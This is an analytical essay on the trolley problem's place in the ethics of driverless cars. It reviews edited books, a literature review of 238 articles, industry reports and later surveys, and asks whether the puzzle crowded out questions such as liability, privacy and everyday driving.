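In 2011 the leading example was war. Lin's *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press* reproduces the preface to *Robot Ethics*, which calls war "perhaps the most prominent and morally problematic use of robots today". The book also has two chapters on robots as sexual partners and three on robots that care for people or serve them. In *Machine Ethics*, the Cambridge anthology edited by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, two chapter titles refer to Asimov's laws of robotics and none refers to a vehicle.

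Wendell Wallach and Peter Asaro's collection, *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics*, includes four essays on care robots and one on cars, Lin's May 2014 magazine article for Wired, "The robot car of tomorrow may just be programmed to hit you". The first three books have 88 chapters between them, a few of which appear in more than one book, and only one of those chapters has a title about cars.

By 2017 the example had changed from military robots to driverless cars. The publisher's description of *Robot Ethics 2.0* says that military robots had received much attention, and presents driverless cars as a case study that raises questions of liability, psychology and trust. The first four chapters are about cars. Two have titles about responsibility, one is about moral uncertainty, and in the other Millar returns to ethics settings. A review in The Philosophers' Magazine nevertheless introduced the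 subject with a dilemma, asking whether a car should hit a child or crash into a pole and kill its passenger. The questions it then listed from those chapters were about who chooses a car's principles and who is liable for the harm it does.

Only *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, subtitled *The Trolley Problem and Beyond*, has a separate part on trolley cases, with eight of the book's 26 chapters. Even in this book, more than two-thirds of the chapters come under other headings: eight under "Ethical issues beyond the trolley problem", five on political philosophy and five on cities.

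Five books are a small sample and not independent. Lin edited *Robot Ethics* and its successor, and Ryan Jenkins edited the successor and *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, so the move from soldiers to cars may partly reflect the interests of one circle of philosophers.

### What the titles leave out

Some chapters use a trolley case without mentioning it in the title, including those by Allen and colleagues and by Pereira and Saptawijaya in *Machine Ethics*. Rob Sparrow's "Turing triage test", which appears in two of the five books, concerns when a machine could take a person's place in a choice about whose life to save. This choice closely resembles the trolley problem, but only the word "triage" in the title hints at it.

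Part headings are misleading too. The trolley part of *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* begins with a chapter on risk distribution, which critics of the puzzle recommended as an alternative. Formosa's chapter on who should choose a car's ethics settings is in the part that goes "beyond" the puzzle, though Millar had raised that question with his tunnel thought experiment.

The count could therefore be wrong by several chapters in each book, but probably not by enough to make the charge against early robot ethics true. At least two chapters of *Machine Ethics* rely on trolley cases, and another fourteen would have to do so to make up a majority.

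### More than half of 238 articles

Journal articles on driverless cars are a better place to look for the puzzle's dominance. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 238 of them, 195 theoretical and 43 empirical. The search, in Scopus and Google Scholar, was for work that combined a term for driverless vehicles with "ethics" or "moral". It returned 720 records, including 324 duplicates and another 158 that were excluded, mostly because they were off the topic or the full text was unavailable.

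Martinho and colleagues found that more than half of the 238 papers they reviewed referred to the trolley problem, and concluded that discussions of it dominate the scientific literature on the ethics of driverless cars. They also found this work fragmented, with little agreement even on whether the puzzle was relevant.

The figure means that at least 120 articles mentioned the puzzle. An article counts whether it analyses trolley cases for twenty pages or dismisses them in a sentence. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* has to describe the puzzle to recommend leaving it, and so do Cunneen and colleagues. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) is about ordinary driving, but its reference list also has at least five works with "trolley" in the title, one of them called "Never mind the trolley".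 An article mainly about the puzzle will almost certainly mention it, so the number of such articles should be no higher than the number that mention it, and could be much lower.

The search would also have missed any article on insurance, road design or data protection that never uses the words "ethics" or "moral". Martinho and colleagues therefore measured how often the puzzle appears in work that describes itself as ethics, which is where one would most expect to find it.

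### Silence in the company reports

Martinho and colleagues then looked for the same issues in what companies publish. In June 2020, 66 companies had permits to test automated cars in California. The researchers found 86 usable documents from 29 of these companies, read the documents for ethical statements, and checked the results with software that searched for keywords on 21 ethical issues.

They found no trolley cases. Companies accepted that their cars would sometimes crash, and wrote about rare "edge cases" that they tested in simulation. Intel described a system that would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the person was running "super-humanly fast". Nuro, which builds small delivery vehicles with nobody inside, came closest to describing a dilemma. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of people outside ahead of its contents. Nuro may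 have been willing to say this because hardly anyone would object to losing groceries to protect a person.

The scholars and the companies both gave priority to what Martinho and colleagues classed as "safety and cybersecurity", but they meant different things by safety. Scholars mostly discussed how to program a car for extreme situations, while companies wrote about sensors, testing, and slowing down where something might be hidden from view. None of the company documents addressed fairness or discrimination.

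People in these companies may still have thought about the puzzle. The documents were written for investors, customers and regulators, and 37 of the 66 companies contributed none. Martinho and colleagues also excluded web pages, using only PDF files so that others could repeat the work. Mercedes-Benz is in their sample, and its parent company, Daimler, had addressed the puzzle publicly in an October 2016 press release correcting von Hugo's remarks. The review left out this kind of document, which Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, cites from Daimler's website.

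Companies also had a legal reason to keep quiet. According to an argument by Wu, summarised by Martinho and colleagues, a car that swerves towards the smaller group saves lives, but its manufacturer may owe punitive damages for deliberately targeting the people it hits. If the car stays on course, more people die but the manufacturer owes only ordinary compensation. Trying to avoid the collision altogether carries the lowest liability, even though it may kill the most people if it fails. Martinho and colleagues thought the argument oversimplified the law, but a manufacturer persuaded by it would have little to gain from publishing a rule about victims. The companies' silence is equally consistent with Twohig's remark, reported by Caradisiac, that engineers don't discuss the question.

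### Later reviews, to 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Martinho and colleagues' count, so it is unclear whether the puzzle's share has grown or shrunk since 2020. Several later reviews seem relevant but aren't enough to answer the question.

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) names trolley problems, public acceptance and accountability as the main ethical problems of driverless cars. Its authors searched for five phrases, including "trolley problem" and "accountability", so they would have found articles about trolley problems whether these were common or rare.

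A larger review appears in Poszler's dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024). Poszler and colleagues analysed 101 publications up to July 2023 on how to apply ethical theories to a car's decisions. They excluded work on liability, public trust, and economic and environmental effects, so the review cannot show how much attention those subjects received. Most of the publications were theoretical and did not address technical implementation, but surveys, simulations and concrete proposals for software had become more common. Trolley cases appear in the review as a way to find out people's preferences, alongside six other approaches that include duties, virtues, consequences and risk.

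Recent writers still describe the field much as Davnall did in 2019. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* says that debates about guidelines mostly concern variations on the puzzle. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, say the same of much existing research on driverless cars. In December 2025 Hölzer wrote in a footnote that the current literature concentrates on crashes in which a car must distribute unavoidable harm. These are informed impressions rather than counts, and a writer about to propose something different has a reason to describe the field this way.

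The puzzle is still in use. In August 2026, Mbrice and colleagues called every imminent collision a trolley problem "in some form" when they introduced their program for learning moral judgments. They acknowledged that Foot never meant the puzzle as an engineering specification, but thought it had quietly become one.

### Why it spread

Philosophers already had material they could apply to driverless cars. Quartz's *The problem with the trolley problem* notes that nearly every introductory ethics course covers the puzzle, which is about a vehicle killing people. Anyone who had taken such a course could see the resemblance, and anyone who had taught one already knew the main cases, distinctions and objections. In Martinho and colleagues' review, 195 of 238 articles were theoretical, which is what one would expect if philosophers were applying arguments they already had. In the blog post *It's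 time to pull switch on trolley* (2017), an ethicist calls the subject "clearly a boon to my discipline" but hopes it will die young.

This explains who wrote the articles better than why they appeared when they did. The trolley cases had been in print for decades by 2012, and driverless trains had been running for almost as long without causing a comparable debate. One difference is that people expected to own or ride in driverless cars on ordinary streets, as in Marcus's school bus example.

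The puzzle also makes it unusually clear that software can contain a moral judgment. Martinho and colleagues suggest that the puzzle seemed to become real because engineers have to program a car for extreme situations in advance. One sentence about a child and a tunnel is enough to make the point to someone with no technical knowledge. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking also contained a moral judgment, but the public learned of it only through a crash investigation, and explaining why it matters takes a paragraph. People who wanted to persuade others that engineering involves values therefore had good reason to use the tunnel example.

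Journalists liked the puzzle for similar reasons. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* cites pieces from The Atlantic, Forbes, The Washington Post, The Guardian, MIT Technology Review and Wired, all published between 2013 and 2018. One is headlined "Should a self-driving car kill the baby or the grandma?" Martinho and colleagues note that ethical debates about transport had traditionally concerned less sensational matters, such as fair pricing and the costs and benefits of projects.

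The press contributed to the academic debate as well as reporting it. Marcus's magazine essay came out two years before the first research publication on such decisions, by Hölzer's dating. Editors of scholarly books also borrowed from magazines, as Wallach and Asaro did with Lin's article. By 2016, according to Goodall, news reports and scientific papers were opening with much the same examples.

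Trolley cases are also cheap to turn into surveys, because a researcher needs only two outcomes and a question. Bonnefon and colleagues paid their respondents only $482 in total for six surveys that appeared in *Science*. Studying how cyclists react to a real car costs far more. But only 43 of the 238 articles, or 18%, were empirical, and not all of those were surveys of this kind. The surveys probably increased the puzzle's fame more than the number of articles about it, though many theoretical papers discuss their results.

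The convenient format has a drawback. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* added time pressure and a third option to a survey of this type, and the answers changed. A team at North Carolina State University has gone further, though its paper still has "trolley" in the subtitle. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the team has replaced the dilemmas with realistic traffic scenarios, which it hopes to put to thousands of people.

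Another explanation is that there was little else to study. Driverless cars had caused few crashes before 2016, so writers had to imagine the harm the cars might do. Hölzer notes that data from real situations is still scarce because the systems legally allowed so far operate in fairly simple conditions. But if a lack of crashes were the main cause, interest in the puzzle should have faded after Elaine Herzberg's death in March 2018. Instead, the Moral Machine results renewed it later that year. The shortage of evidence helps explain why the debate started, but not why it continued after investigators had published detailed accounts of real failures.

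Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. The timing best fits a combination in which the philosophical literature supplied the arguments and the prospect of driverless cars going on sale to the public gave journalists and their readers a reason to care.

### Did it crowd out other questions?

Critics have named many subjects that deserved more attention. Basl and Behrends list how driverless cars should interact with human drivers, who is responsible for crashes, and what happens to people whose jobs the cars replace. Hölzer adds that poor and rural people may not get access to the cars at all. Cunneen and colleagues wanted more work on data privacy, on how people and cars interact, and on how a car perceives and classifies its surroundings. Classification, for example, played a part in the Tempe crash.

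*What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) makes a similar complaint from within machine learning, arguing that researchers had given the puzzle more importance than its real use justified. It also points out that nobody asks whether human drivers think about the trolley problem when they are about to crash.

The puzzle crowded these subjects out only if people would otherwise have written more about them, and a count of articles doesn't measure that. Suppose that 100 of the 238 articles were mainly about trolley cases. If the people who wrote them would otherwise have written about privacy or liability, those subjects lost up to 100 articles. If most of them were moral philosophers who came to driverless cars only because of the puzzle, the other subjects lost very little.

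The charge is weakest for responsibility. Martinho and colleagues found that accountability and human control had recently received considerable attention, and the first part of *Robot Ethics 2.0* is called "Moral and Legal Responsibility". City planning also had its own literature. In *Sociomobility of the 21st century*, Kassens-Noor, Dake and colleagues (2020) reviewed 185 peer-reviewed articles on the social side of driverless cars and the future city, not far short of the 238 articles on ethics, although the two sets may overlap. They still called this literature "infant". Philosophers who felt that nobody was discussing cities may not have read the journals where this work appeared.

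Everyday driving is a better example of neglect. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues observe that driverless cars often seem to follow traffic rules strictly where a sensible human driver would bend them. They designed a supervisor that checks whether a car's behaviour conflicts with the reasons that drivers, vulnerable road users and policymakers would have, and makes the car replan its path if it does. Their paper appeared in 2025, after robotaxis had been carrying passengers for years. In San Francisco the fire chief had already recorded 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews in 2023, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. The robotaxis stopped in front of fire stations and ran over hoses, problems that no trolley case would have prepared anyone for.

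Counting articles may also miss the most plausible version of the charge, which concerns public attention. The Moral Machine collected nearly 40 million answers to its dilemmas from people who had probably never seen an article on classification errors. By early 2018, the World Economic Forum was reporting that the puzzle had entered the policy debate on regulating driverless cars. Journals can publish articles on many subjects, but a legislative hearing or a news report has room for only a few questions, so the puzzle could crowd out others, as Smith had complained in 2015.

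### What its defenders credit it with

Some people think the puzzle enlarged the field. Hölzer says that research on crash dilemmas drew attention to the ethics of technology, especially the emerging study of driverless cars. If so, some of the work on privacy, access and cities that criticizes the puzzle may have found readers because of it. The later chapters of *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* are one possible example, since the book uses the trolley problem to attract readers.

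*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* defends the Moral Machine by arguing that its data contributed to the ethical and legal debate about regulating dilemmas. The data did contribute to the debate, but the results came too late to shape the German commission's ban on choosing by age. At most, lawmakers learned from them that the ban might be unpopular.

Researchers who study more realistic problems have also found the puzzle's name useful. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* uses the phrase "continuous trolley problem", which helps readers who know only the tram case see that a car's position in its lane raises a similar question. Keeling makes the larger claim that the cases help identify moral principles that apply to real collisions.

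Researchers can also use trolley cases to get answers from people whose companies publish none. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts who work on designing, deploying or regulating driverless cars. They gave each expert two trolley-like cases, asked for an opinion, and then changed the details to see what would make the expert reconsider. Cases used this way don't have to resemble a likely crash, as long as they reveal which principles matter to the people who decide how the cars behave.
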